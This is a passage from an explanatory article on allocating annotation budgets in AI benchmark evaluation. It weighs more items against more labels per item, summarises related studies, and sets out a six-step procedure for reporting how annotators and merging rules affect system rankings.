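A simple calculation explains that result. Suppose A's lead over B varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 30 points, and each annotator's judgement adds independent noise of another 30. With 900 labels in all and K labels per item, there are 900/K items, and the standard error of the average lead is

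√(30²K/900 + 30²/900) = √(K + 1)

This is 1.4 points with one label per item, 2.0 with three and 3.2 with nine. Extra labels on an item reduce only the noise from annotators, while a new item also reduces the noise from sampling items.

Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a related result for majority vote in *Don't Label Twice*. To find the more accurate of two binary classifiers on a fixed budget, it is best to label as many items as possible once each, rather than collect several labels per item and take the majority. The labels should still come from many annotators.

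Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, reached a different conclusion for other ways of scoring. They simulated pairs of systems from five sets of human ratings, such as judgements of toxicity and chatbot safety, and looked for the smallest total number of labels that would separate the systems reliably. On every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough for at least one metric, but these smallest sets of labels nearly always had more than ten labels per item.

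The two findings are compatible because they concern different targets. One label per item can help show which system matches the majority more often, but not whether annotators would split 60 to 40 or 95 to 5 on that item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, therefore recommend using more items when measuring majority-vote accuracy and more annotators per item when scores are based on the full range of opinion.

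The number of annotators needed depends on the metric. In simulations by Homan and colleagues, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings per item to separate two systems by their average error. When they instead counted the items on which each system came closer to the human ratings, using more items with fewer ratings each worked better.

The budget can differ between systems. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) proposes choosing which model to evaluate next as results come in, so that the better models receive more labels. The method still evaluates the models on the same items as far as possible.

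### A reporting procedure

A benchmark's organisers can report the effect of their annotators in six steps.

1. Choose the main merging rule before looking at the ranking. State how it handles ties, who adjudicates, and why it suits the benchmark's use.
2. Publish every individual label with a code for the annotator who gave it and their annotator group, along with the systems' outputs. The 2025 Learning with Disagreements data has such codes. Leave out names and any details that could identify someone in a small group.
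3. Give the number of items, annotators and labels per item, and say how many items each person labelled.
4. Score the same outputs against each annotator and each group, or against random halves if individuals labelled too little. List the pairs of systems that swap, together with τ.
5. Resample both items and annotators, and give each system a range of ranks. If there are too few annotators to resample, say that the range covers only the choice of items.
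6. Repeat the ranking with at least one other merging rule and name the systems that change places. For the ten comments, the entry would be that System A leads by 8 to 7 under majority vote and System B by 7.3 to 7.0 under averaging.
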